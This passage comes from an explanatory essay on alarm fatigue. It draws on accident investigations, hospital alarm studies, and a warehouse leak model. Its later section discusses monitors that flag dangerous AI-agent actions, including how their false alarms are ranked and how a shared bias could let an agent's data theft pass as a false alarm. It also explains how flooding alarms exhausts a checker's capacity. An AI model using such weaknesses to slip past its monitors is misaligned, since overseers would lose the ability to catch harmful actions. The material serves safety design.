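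None of these studies directly tests whether false alarms teach a language-model agent to ignore a true one. Chu and Huang included nine situations about responding to alarms, but three decisions are too few for a long run of false alarms. Gallego varied the rate of false warnings in grid puzzles, but the agent received them after it had acted, as lessons for its next attempt, so it never had to decide whether a new warning was worth checking. No published experiment appears to have varied the share of false alarms in an agent's past and then measured its response to the next alarm.

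Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give copies of the same agent records of 200 earlier alarms, of which 1%, 5% or 50% were true, and then give each copy the same new alarm. The records would need to be the same length, because length alone might reduce a model's attention. Varying the effort a check takes and the harm from a missed hazard would show whether the agent was following the break-even rule or just checking less after more false alarms. Another version could show the agent the outcomes of only the alarms it checked, to test whether it stops checking permanently.

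## When discounting an alarm ends in disaster

Nobody seems to have run that experiment on AI agents, but investigators have documented accidents in which people or software had stopped responding fully to alarms that were often false. Discounting such alarms is usually harmless and often correct. It becomes dangerous when the loss is irreversible, the hazard becomes more common, there is no other safeguard, many copies of one agent ignore the same alarm, or an attacker causes the false alarms.

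### Losses that cannot be undone

Suppose most leaks in the warehouse disperse harmlessly, but one in 1,000 starts a fire that destroys the building, which is worth a million units. Over 10,000 readings, an agent that ignores every alarm saves 509 checks and has a 99% chance of avoiding a fire, so its results nearly always look better than those of an agent that checks. But it would need almost 2,000 periods of this length without a fire to save the value of one warehouse, and it can expect a fire about once every 100 periods. After 100 periods, there is a 63% chance that the warehouse has burned down, compared with about 5% if the agent had checked every alarm.

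The break-even rule still works here if the agent knows how bad a fire would be. About 1.9 in 100,000 alarms signal a leak that would start a fire, which is 19 times the break-even rate of one in a million. But an agent that learns only from its own losses will probably never have seen a fire, so it will conclude that ignoring alarms is harmless. A few losses could correct this habit if they were small and frequent, but the first fire would destroy the warehouse before the agent could apply what it learned.

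### A hazard that becomes more common

In the earlier example, each leak does 100 units of harm. The table shows what happens over 10,000 readings if ageing valves make these leaks ten times as frequent and the detector stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 10 | 100 |
| Alarms | 509 | 590 |
| True alarms | 9.5 | 95 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 16% |
| Loss if the agent ignores every alarm | 1,000 | 10,000 |
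| Loss if the agent checks every alarm | 559 | 1,090 |

If a check took 2 units instead of 1, the agent would have been right to ignore the alarms before the change, since their precision was just below the break-even level of 2%. After the change, their precision is eight times the break-even level. But an agent that has stopped checking gets no feedback on the alarms it ignores, so its estimate of their precision stays at 1.9%.

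The agent's one clue is that the number of alarms has risen by 16%, which is more than chance would usually produce over 10,000 readings. The rise is small even though leaks have increased tenfold, because most alarms are still false. More frequent floor cleaning could cause the same rise, and the agent could not tell the difference without checking some of the alarms.

### Missing backups and identical agents

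A second safeguard can make it right to ignore an alarm. Suppose sprinklers and vents prevent the harm from 90% of the leaks the agent ignores. Ignoring every alarm then loses 100 units instead of 1,000, while checking them all still loses more than 500. The break-even precision rises from 1% to 10%, so the agent should stop checking.

If someone disconnects the vents to save electricity, the agent's habit of discounting the alarm immediately becomes wrong, although the alarm has not changed. The person who disconnects them may not know that the agent relies on them. A backup helps much less if it fails for the same reasons as the agent, for example because both depend on the same detector.

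Copies of one agent are especially likely to fail together. Suppose 1,000 warehouses have the same faulty valve, and all the valves leak on the same night. If the agents had learned separately, each with the earlier 27% chance of giving up on its detector, about 270 would ignore the alarm. If they had learned from one shared record, either all of them would ignore it or none would. The average number of ignored leaks is the same, but a fire service that can handle 300 emergencies at once would usually cope if the agents had learned separately and might be overwhelmed if they had shared a record.

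Copies of a language model have the same training even if they never share records. If many companies used the small model that Canale trained, they could all miss the same unfamiliar attack at the same time. Asking several copies may not help much, since majority voting did not reduce missed attacks in ALERT-BENCH.

### False alarms set off on purpose

In the examples so far, false alarms have come from accidents such as splashes of cleaning fluid, but people can also cause them deliberately. A burglar can set off an alarm on several nights until the owner stops checking, and then break in. Security researchers have studied the equivalent attack on computer networks, in which an intruder sends harmless traffic that matches the patterns a detection system looks for. Programs that automate this attack have existed since the early 2000s.

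Such a flood can work in two ways. First, it can make the alarm less believable. In the original warehouse, an attacker who added 441 false alarms to the usual 509 would lower precision to 1%, the break-even level. If the attacker added any more, an agent that heard only the siren and relied on its long-run average precision would ignore every alarm. An agent still learning about the detector could start ignoring alarms much sooner.

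An attacker can also use up the agent's checks. If an agent uses all 200 of its checks on randomly chosen leak alarms, it has a 39% chance of investigating any given alarm when there are the usual 509. If the attacker raises the total to 5,000, the chance falls to 4%. This works even on an agent that never loses trust in the detector, and it may take the attacker little effort, because setting off an alarm is often easier than investigating one.

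In the first case, the agent wrongly assumes that the next alarm will resemble the earlier ones. That assumption is reasonable when splashes of cleaning fluid cause the false alarms, because the splashes have nothing to do with whether there is a leak. But an attacker can cause false alarms on purpose and choose when to break in, so an alarm's record can be worst just before a real break-in. If 500 alarms in an hour almost never happen by accident, the flood is itself evidence of an attack, and the agent should worry more about an attack even though it should trust each alarm less.

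Researchers have shown that a flood of alarms can overload detection software or fill an analyst's queue, but not how long people keep distrusting an alarm afterwards. Laboratory studies of false alarms offer only indirect evidence about this, because their participants didn't face an opponent who was setting off alarms deliberately.

### Tempe, 2018: a second of delay

None of the three accidents below involved an attacker. In the first, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, outside any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

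The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

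The software then waited one second, because Uber had programmed a delay, called action suppression, for any emergency that required hard braking. During that second the software was supposed to verify the hazard or look for another path, and the human operator could take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually, 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 mph.

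Uber's engineers had discounted the alarm in advance, for every emergency of this kind. They worried that the software would detect hazards that were not there and brake or swerve violently, which can itself cause a crash. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It criticized Uber for combining the delay with a design that would not brake merely to make a collision less severe, and for having too few other safeguards.

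The delay alone probably made only a modest difference. Uber also limited how quickly the car could increase its braking. By a rough calculation, braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed to 30–35 mph. Police tests found that the car could brake much harder. At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, and it was about 22 metres from her when the software recognised the emergency. With immediate full braking, the car might therefore have just avoided her or hit her at low speed, though real brakes take a moment to reach full force.

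The lack of a working backup mattered more. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars would interfere and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

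Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months earlier. The remaining operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. People tend to stop watching an automated system that seldom fails, so the human backup was least reliable in the kind of rare emergency where the software depended on it.

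The loss was irreversible, but there is no sign that the hazard had recently become more common. Operators said they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it, yet the software did not account for it. Uber's other Volvo test cars of that model ran the same software and shared the weakness, though only one encountered the hazard. The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs among the contributing factors.

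Uber gradually removed the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. But the new tests had a top speed of 25 mph instead of 45, and Uber had changed other parts of the software too, so the delay may have been necessary before the crash.

### Washington, 2009: thousands of routine alarms

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the driver of the moving train. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the collision to a fault in the equipment that detected trains.

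Metro's track was divided into sections, each with an electrical signal running through the rails. A train's wheels diverted the signal, so the control system treated a section with no signal as occupied. Most faults were therefore safe, because a broken circuit made an empty section look occupied. But at Fort Totten, a faulty module produced a false signal that closely resembled the real one, so the section looked empty even when a train was standing in it.

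The control centre's software could detect signs of both kinds of fault. Each week it issued about 5,000 alarms for sections that seemed occupied without a train and about 3,000 for sections that seemed empty when the pattern of train movements suggested otherwise, or one alarm every 75 seconds on average. About 100 of the network's 3,000 sections produced most of them, often because a circuit was "bobbing", or switching back and forth with no train nearby.

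Because bobbing was so common, Metro classified both types of alarm as minor. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it. Another feature removed a train from the display, without an alarm, after 30 seconds with no sign of it. This feature was meant to clear more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week, but it would also remove a real train that the track circuits had lost.

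This was a reasonable way to keep the screens readable, since few of the alarms can have signalled immediate danger. The mistake was to apply the same rule to a bobbing circuit and to one that persistently failed to detect trains. The NTSB inferred from the number of alarms that controllers would have been "thoroughly desensitized", but nobody had measured their responses. Even a perfectly attentive controller might not have prevented the accident, because it was unclear what controllers were supposed to do about such an alarm and their displays were not designed to warn of collisions.

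Five days earlier, on 17 June, a crew had replaced a component in the Fort Totten section and had to increase the power of its transmitter. This strengthened the false signal, and from then on nearly every train that entered the section went undetected. The resulting alarms cleared automatically, like thousands of others that week. Anyone judging them by the network's overall record would not have known that they had become far more serious at this one location.

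For five days, the fault caused no disaster because most trains had enough momentum to roll through the faulty section. A train that the system could not detect received no speed command and began to brake as a precaution, but the system usually detected it again when it reached the next section. On 22 June, a train entered the faulty section at only about 25 mph because of congestion ahead, and stopped inside it. The system then sent the train behind it a command to accelerate to 55 mph. That train's driver applied the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence kept her from seeing the stopped train in time to avoid hitting it.

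People closer to the equipment had also dismissed signs of trouble. The crew that replaced the component noticed the circuit bobbing, reported it and left. Another crew saw it bobbing the next day but did not report it, because the problem seemed to have gone away. Train drivers briefly lost their speed commands in the section but did not report it either, since this often happened when there was a train ahead.

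No independent system kept trains apart if the track circuits failed. Later tests found the unwanted oscillation that had caused the false signal in both the transmitter and receiver of 82 track sections, eight of which needed correction.

The NTSB named the faulty module and Metro's failure to adopt an improved test throughout the network as the probable cause, rather than the ignored alarms. Metro had developed that test after two near-collisions in 2005, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed knew about it. The NTSB also blamed poor maintenance guidance from the manufacturer, Metro's lack of a safety culture and weak outside oversight. The design of the older carriages, which crumpled badly, increased the death toll.

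### Guam, 1997: a warning reduced to a ring

Korean Air Flight 801 crashed into a hill about three miles short of the airport in Guam on 6 August 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. Guam's air traffic controllers had a computer system meant to warn them when an aircraft flew too low, so that they could radio the crew. According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had deliberately disabled most of it.

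The system originally covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the airport's radar. In 1993, the FAA developed new software that suppressed warnings within 54 nautical miles, and it began using the software in February 1995. This left a ring one nautical mile wide, which had less than 4% of the original area and was far from the runway. The FAA had switched the alarm off rather than discounting it, but the motive was the same. FAA representatives described the change as a temporary way to reduce nuisance warnings, although the agency could not document the specific reasons. The FAA's account of the accident refers to "reliability concerns".

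The temporary change lasted more than two years. FAA inspectors recorded it in July 1995, but only as information that required no action. A software update in 1996 kept the restriction, and the report of an inspection in April 1997 did not mention it. Each uneventful month may have made the missing warning seem less important, but crashes of this kind are so rare that a month without one was little evidence of that.

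The FAA restored the full system 17 days after the crash, with adjustments to reduce false alerts, and controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day. There may have been more before the adjustments, but the break-even rule suggests that 18 would have been well worth tolerating. If each took a minute of a controller's time, handling them for a century would take about 11,000 hours. Preventing one crash like this one in that time would save a life for every 48 hours of work. The benefit would be smaller if controllers came to ignore the warnings, or if a crew did not respond to the radio call.

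The crew of Flight 801 did have warnings in the cockpit. An automatic voice called out the aircraft's height above the ground, and at "five hundred" the flight engineer reacted with surprise, but the crew continued the descent. Twelve seconds before impact, the voice announced that the aircraft had reached its minimum height. Three seconds later it warned about the rate of descent, and the first officer said the rate was okay. The NTSB calculated that if the captain had abandoned the landing at the minimum-height call, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet.

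Nothing in the NTSB's explanation suggests that earlier false alarms had taught the crew to distrust the voice, even though their response looks like discounting. The captain was tired, expected to see the runway at any moment and was confused about whether the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was working. The NTSB said the probable cause was the captain's handling of the approach and the other crew members' failure to challenge it. Fatigue, poor training and the FAA's suppression of the altitude warning contributed.

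The hazard may also have become more common in the weeks before the crash. The guidance beam had been out of service since 7 July for rebuilding, so crews had to descend in steps, checking their distance and height against a chart. That makes it easier to descend too early, so the altitude warning was most needed then. Nobody seems to have reconsidered the restriction when the beam was shut down. The cockpit warnings and the other crew members were real backups, but they failed together because everyone in the cockpit understood the approach in much the same way. A second computer system for controllers displayed a visual warning, but only six seconds before the crash.

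### Moscow, 1983: an alarm that was right to disbelieve

Accident reports give a one-sided view of discounting because they examine alarms that people wrongly ignored and leave out the thousands that were ignored correctly. The best-known person to have discounted an alarm correctly is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who commanded an early-warning bunker south of Moscow.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that this was a tense period in which the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. According to TIME, the job of Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was to confirm an attack to Soviet leaders, who would then retaliate while the American missiles were still in the air.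 He told his commanders that the alarm was false, and he was right. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for rocket exhaust.

According to Physics Today, Petrov discounted the alarm mainly because he expected a real attack to use a barrage of missiles, since five could not cripple the Soviet Union. The small number was good evidence of a false alarm, even though the satellite system reported the highest level of certainty. Suppose that only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, while a malfunction would nearly always show only a few. Someone who started with even odds should then lower their estimate of the chance of an attack to about 2%. Petrov also doubted the satellite technology, and he had reason to judge its reliability separately from the confidence it reported.

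The possible losses were also a reason to disbelieve the warning, which is unusual for a safety alarm. Unlike a check in the warehouse, confirming the attack could have started a nuclear war that nobody could undo, and it could not have stopped missiles already in flight. In a 2015 TIME interview, Petrov recalled putting the chance of a real attack at 50% and not wanting to be responsible for a third world war. He could reasonably refuse to confirm the attack even at those odds. A Soviet planner might have objected that the threat of retaliation deters an attack only if officers are willing to report one.

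In these accounts, Petrov had no long series of false alarms to learn from, unlike an operator who has heard the same siren hundreds of times. He relied on the details of this particular warning, whereas Metro's software deleted alarms by category, regardless of what was happening on that section of track.

People can easily forget how uncertain he was, because the alarm turned out to be false. Some retellings also mix up what he knew at the time with what he learned later. For example, ground-based radar showed no missiles, but it could not have detected any until several minutes after launch. The lack of a detection was weak evidence of a false alarm at first, and became strong evidence only once missiles should have been in view.

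His success also doesn't show that dismissing small attacks was a safe rule. An enemy might have fired a few missiles first to destroy command posts or disrupt communications. If the Americans had known that Soviet officers would disbelieve a warning of five missiles, they would have had a reason to begin an attack that way.

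## Making alarms more reliable

Engineers can make an alarm more reliable by adding a delay before it sounds, changing its threshold, requiring confirmation from a second sensor, or attaching an estimate of how likely the hazard is. Most of these changes also hide some true alarms. Studies usually count how many alarms a change removes, but few also measure how many hazards are missed as a result.

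### Delays and lower limits

With a delay, an alarm sounds only if the reading stays beyond its limit for a set time. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms from oxygen and pulse monitors on 49 premature infants in Nairobi, Kenya. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have left about 72,000 alarms, or roughly 4 per hour of monitoring instead of 35.

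Masabo and colleagues did not check which alarms were true or needed action, so it is unclear what that delay would have hidden. Many short alarms probably came from movement or harmless fluctuations. But the infants were at risk of pauses in breathing, and a series of brief oxygen drops might matter even if each one ended without help. An infant who did not recover would also wait 30 seconds longer for a nurse. Masabo and colleagues recommend a 15-second delay, although their table of default settings already lists one.

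Switching off high-oxygen alarms for infants breathing ordinary air could also have removed many alarms at little risk. About 57% of the oxygen alarms were for high readings, which can signal a danger to the eyes of premature infants receiving extra oxygen but are reassuring in infants breathing ordinary air. The study's protocol recommended this change, but staff did not always make it.

Delaying alarms can silence true ones as well as false ones. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1998), in *Influence of pulse oximeter settings on the frequency of alarms*, reanalysed oxygen readings from 200 patients recovering from surgery. With the alarm limit at 90%, there were 1,535 alarms, of which 830 were true. An 18-second delay would have removed about 82% of the alarms, leaving about 276. Even if all of those were true, the delay would have silenced about 554 of the 830 true alarms. The silenced alarms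 were for drops in oxygen that ended within 18 seconds. Many of these drops may have needed no treatment, but we can't tell from a calculation on old recordings.

Lowering the limit to 85% removed as many alarms as the 18-second delay, but fewer of the removed alarms were false. This would make sense if a loose sensor often gives readings well below both the old and new limits, while a patient whose oxygen is really falling may spend some time between them.

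The same researchers had already tested the lower limit in a randomised trial of 647 recovery-room patients, reported in *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia* (Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, 1997). The lower limit reduced the number of alarms from 1,007 to 395, with about 220 fewer false alarms and about 390 fewer true ones. However, the share of patients whose oxygen stayed at or below 90% for more than a minute rose from 11% to 20%, and the share at or below 85% rose from 2% to 6%, probably because staff heard the alarm later and had less time to act.

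AAMI (2011), an American association for medical technology, reports that Johns Hopkins Hospital reduced oxygen alarms in one unit by 63% by lowering the limit from 90% to 88%. Fewer alarms are not enough to call the change a success, because the figure does not show whether patients then spent longer with low oxygen.

### New settings and staff training

Hospitals often change several alarm settings at once and train nurses to use them. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot project at a 20-bed intensive-care unit in Texas that reduced alarms from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day. About 92% of the reduction came from types of alarm that the team had switched off, mostly those for irregular heartbeats. All other alarms fell by only about 4%.

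Switching off an alarm can be safe if another one covers the same hazard. The team disabled the alarm for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, because a more general alarm also detected it. But the project did not measure whether nurses missed anything or responded faster. The 24 nurses who completed surveys before and after the changes reported almost the same attitudes to alarms both times, and half still wanted more training.

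The monitors themselves were hard to use. In a later simulation at the same hospital, Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, asked 30 intensive-care nurses to complete 40 common tasks. Half could not change the lower limit of a blood-pressure alarm to a specified value, which limits how much it helps to advise nurses to adjust alarms to each patient.

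An Iranian project appeared to improve nurses' responses to alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021) gave 60 intensive-care nurses a manual and workshops, and observed the unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after. The share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. False alarms fell from 552 (79.5% of all alarms) to 255 (48.9%).

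The number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245 after the training. The percentage rose because total alarms fell by a larger proportion, from 694 to 522. True alarms rose from 142 to 267, so at least 22 of them did not receive an effective response. Before the training, there were enough effective responses to cover every true alarm, though some probably went to false ones. The project had no comparison group, so other changes in the unit or its patients may explain part of the result.

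A simulation with random assignment gives clearer evidence that removing unimportant alarms affects behaviour. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018), Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues had 30 nurses and nursing assistants respond to alarms while doing other tasks. One group faced 18 alarms, ten of which needed no action. The other faced the same sequence with seven of those ten removed. The second group answered 86.7% of its alarms, compared with 68.9% in the first, and made mistakes on 2.6% of the alarms it answered, compared with 9.5% in the first. But because it had 11 alarms instead of 18, the second group answered fewer in total, about 9.5 per person compared with 12.4, and these totals do not show whether it answered more of the eight that needed action.

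Few projects have tested such changes in randomised trials on real wards. In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned four children's wards to discuss patients with many alarms at their daily safety meetings, while four other wards continued as before. The intervention did not significantly change the wards' overall alarm rates, probably because staff discussed fewer than one patient per ward per day.

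For the patients they did discuss, alarms fell by 97 a day more than for other patients. This second comparison did not randomise individual patients. The researchers gave each ward a list of up to four patients to discuss, choosing those who had set off the most urgent alarms in the previous four hours. The most common change was to stop monitoring the child altogether, which removes true alarms along with false ones. The researchers found no later emergency that they attributed to the changes, but 580 discussions are too few to rule out a rare harm.

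Monitoring that produces few alarms can still help patients. *Non-Invasive Continuous Respiratory Monitoring on General Hospital Wards*, a systematic review, includes a 2010 study in which ward monitors produced about four alerts per patient per day. Transfers to intensive care fell from 2.1% to 1.1% of patients with these monitors, and serious events fell from 0.34% to 0.12%. A 2014 study also found fewer serious events (0.09% of patients versus 0.63%) but almost no change in transfers. The other four studies found no statistically significant differences in these outcomes, although serious events fell from 28% to 18% in one. All six studies tested adding monitors to wards, so they do not show what happens when a hospital reduces the alarms from monitors it already has.

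### Two detectors that must agree

Instead of waiting longer, an alarm can wait for a second sensor. Suppose the warehouse installs two leak detectors, each with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and sounds the alarm only when both are triggered. If their errors are independent, both rates are multiplied by themselves:

hit rate = 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%

false-alarm rate = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

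Over 10,000 readings with ten leaks, the pair gives about 9 true alarms and 25 false ones. Precision is 9.025/34, or about 27%, compared with 1.9% for a single detector, but the share of leaks missed rises from 5% to almost 10%. The table also includes the opposite rule, in which either detector can sound the alarm. As before, a check costs 1 unit, a missed leak costs 100, and the agent checks every alarm.

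| Rule | Alarms | Precision | Missed leaks | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 509 | 1.9% | 0.5 | 559 |
| Both must agree | 34 | 27% | 1.0 | 132 |
| Either is enough | 984 | 1.0% | 0.03 | 987 |

Requiring the detectors to agree saves 475 checks but misses about 0.475 more leaks, so it is the better rule if a leak does less than 1,000 units of harm. If a leak does more harm than that, the agent does better with a single detector, despite its false alarms.

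Shared faults can remove most of this benefit. Suppose splashes of cleaning fluid cause a fifth of each detector's false alarms and always set off both. Splashes alone produce a joint false alarm on 1% of safe readings, four times the rate if all errors were independent. Together with the remaining independent errors, they raise the pair's false alarms from 25 to about 116 and lower its precision from 27% to about 7%.

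If splashes cause half of the false alarms, precision is only 3.4% and the total loss is about 363 units, compared with the 276 units possible with one detector and a better threshold. If splashes cause all of the false alarms, the second detector removes none of them and adds missed leaks. Two different kinds of sensor, such as a vapour detector and a pressure gauge on the pipe, may therefore be more useful than two identical ones.

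### Checking heart alarms against the pulse

Intensive-care monitors already use several sensors on each patient. If the electrical signal suggests that the heart has stopped but the blood-pressure line shows a strong, regular pulse, the electrical signal is probably wrong. In 2015, PhysioNet, which publishes medical recordings for research, held a competition to see how well programs could use such comparisons.

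*Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015), a competition page, describes 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening heart rhythms. Entrants received 750 to develop their programs, and the organisers kept 500 for testing. A sample program checked whether the blood-pressure signal was good enough to use. If it was, the program calculated the heart rate from that signal and silenced the alarm if the rate contradicted the alarm. If there was no blood-pressure signal, the program used the pulse from an oxygen sensor.

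Alarms for a stopped heart needed their own rule, because a missing pulse looks like a bad signal. The sample program silenced these alarms only if there was a clear pulse. The organisers warned that the method was particularly unsuitable for two of the most dangerous rhythms, ventricular tachycardia and ventricular fibrillation.

The winning programs silenced 88% of false alarms but also 8% of true ones, according to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*. With another 30 seconds of data after the alarm, they silenced 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones, but 30 seconds is a long delay if the patient's heart has stopped.

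The competition's scoring rule influenced this balance:

score = correct decisions / (correct decisions + false alarms kept + 5 × true alarms silenced)

The winning score without extra data was about 0.81. Near that level, a program raises its score by silencing any alarm with less than about a 19% chance of being true. Under the break-even rule, that threshold makes answering a true alarm worth only about five checks, which seems far too low for a life-threatening rhythm. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because it excluded alarms on which the expert reviewers could not reach a two-thirds majority.

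Sensors on the same patient can also fail together. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (2026) explains that movement and loose sensors can produce heart signals that closely resemble a dangerous rhythm. Movement can disturb the pulse signal too, so the pulse sensor may be least reliable when the program needs it to check the heart signal.

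Later programs learned from a larger collection of alarms for ventricular tachycardia. *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (2025) reports an area under the ROC curve above 0.96. This means the program would score a randomly chosen true alarm higher than a randomly chosen false one more than 96% of the time. A hospital would still have to choose the score below which to silence an alarm.

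*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) describes a program that can keep an alarm, silence it or defer it for review. The user limits the share of silenced alarms that may be true, and the program uses a statistical test to look for a setting that meets this limit with 95% confidence. In a test set of 482 alarms, the program silenced 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of true ones with a 5% limit, and 87.4% of false alarms and 8.8% of true ones with a 10% limit.

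The stricter limit silenced about 258 false alarms and two true ones. Loosening the limit silenced about 43 more false alarms but ten more true ones. The first false alarms to be silenced are usually easy to recognise, but the rest look much more like real emergencies.

A 2% limit could almost never be certified, largely because there were too few labelled alarms. The guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent, but many came from the same recordings. A limit on the share of silenced alarms that are true can also be misleading when hazards are rare. In the warehouse, only 1.9% of leak alarms are true, so silencing all of them would satisfy a 5% limit.

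### Graded alarms

Unlike an ordinary siren, a graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, shows how likely the hazard is. The table divides the leak detector's 509 alarms into three grades, using the earlier thresholds and bell curves.

| Grade | Vapour reading (standard deviations above the safe average) | Alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Above 3.00 | 20 | 31% |
| Medium | 2.35 to 3.00 | 83 | 2.6% |
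| Low | 1.645 to 2.35 | 406 | 0.3% |

The break-even precision is 1%, so the agent should check high and medium alarms and ignore low ones. Its total loss is then about 276 units, the same as if an engineer had raised the threshold to 2.35. But the agent still receives the low alarms, and can check them if it has a reason to, such as when valves have started to fail. An agent that can make only 20 checks can also use all 20 on high alarms and find about six of the ten leaks.

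Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants steered a cursor while a simulated monitor used colours or spoken messages to indicate how likely a signal was. These graded alarms could help participants divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey found that participants trusted graded alarms more than ordinary ones, and performed better at both responding to them and doing another task. Both studies used laboratory tasks, so they do not show how people treat a low-likelihood alarm after months in which it has always been false.

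The grades also have to be accurate. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) describes a program that labels each hospital alarm with the probability that it is false. The program bases this estimate on the sensor's battery, the age of the electrodes, and whether the patient has left the bed or changed position. It weights these indicators equally, although a patient's movement might cause far more false alarms than an old battery. The researchers tested the program only in a simulation, so its percentages may not match how often such alarms are false in a real hospital.

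An inaccurate label could be worse than no label. If a patient turned over in bed just before their heart stopped, the program might mark the alarm as probably false, and a busy nurse might leave it until later.

### Ranking false alarms about AI agents

Developers use monitoring programs to flag dangerous actions by AI agents, but these programs also raise many false alarms. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors in four combinations of monitor and dataset. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were about safe behaviour. Raising the monitors' thresholds would not have helped much, because false and true alarms received similar scores.

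One method ranks the alarms so that human reviewers see those most likely to be false first. It starts with 40 records of agent behaviour that is known to be safe and set off no alarm, and a collection of unlabelled alarms. A program then learns which alarms most resemble safe behaviour.

The 40 examples are unrepresentative because the monitor classified them correctly, while the reviewers are looking for safe behaviour that it wrongly flagged as dangerous. The method therefore shifts the safe examples towards the point where the monitor would have raised an alarm. It also avoids treating all flagged behaviour as dangerous during training. Several models produce rankings, and a final model learns from the order they agree on.

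In the main test, 239 of the 510 alarms were false. The table compares the new ranking, averaged over repeated runs, with one based on the monitors' own scores.

| Alarms reviewed | False alarms found using the monitors' scores | False alarms found using the new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 12 | 22.7 |
| 52 | 24 | 37 |
| 104 | 50 | 65 |

Ranking alarms by the monitors' scores worked about as well as ordering them randomly. The new method did much better at the top of the list and also beat eight earlier methods of the same general kind. In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, it found 94 false alarms in the first 5% of its list, compared with 66 for a leading earlier method.

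The ranking does not silence any alarms, so a mistake can delay a true alarm but not remove it. Reviewers who start with the probable false alarms will leave most of the dangerous cases until later, which matters if an agent is still running. A team that could check only a few alarms and wanted to stop harm would need to start at the other end of the list. Even then, the ranking might not help much, because across the whole list it placed a false alarm ahead of a true one in only about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

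Agreement between the models is not strong evidence that an alarm is false because, as Yan and colleagues point out, it cannot reveal a bias that all the models share. If every model had learned that routine file transfers were safe, they might all rank an agent's theft of data among the most probable false alarms.

### When the hazard is very rare

About half of the alarms in Yan and colleagues' main test were true, partly because the datasets contained many examples of dangerous behaviour. At a company where only one action in 10,000 was dangerous, a monitor with the leak detector's hit and false-alarm rates would be correct in about one of every 500 alarms.

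Better detectors help, but when a hazard is rare, even much better ones can produce mostly false alarms. If a hazard occurred once in a million readings, the warehouse's pair of independent detectors would be right in only about one of every 2,800 alarms, even though both must agree to raise an alarm.

As in Axelsson's example of network intruders, half of the alarms would be true only if the false-alarm rate were about as low as the base rate, here one in a million. An engineer would need about three million safe readings without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate was below that. Only about three real hazards could be expected in that time, too few to measure the hit rate with any precision.

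## Rules for when an agent may dismiss an alarm

Agents will keep dismissing alarms no matter how much engineers improve the alarms, but designers can set rules for which alarms an agent must check anyway, when it must stop at once, and when a person should decide instead.

### Random checks of dismissed alarms

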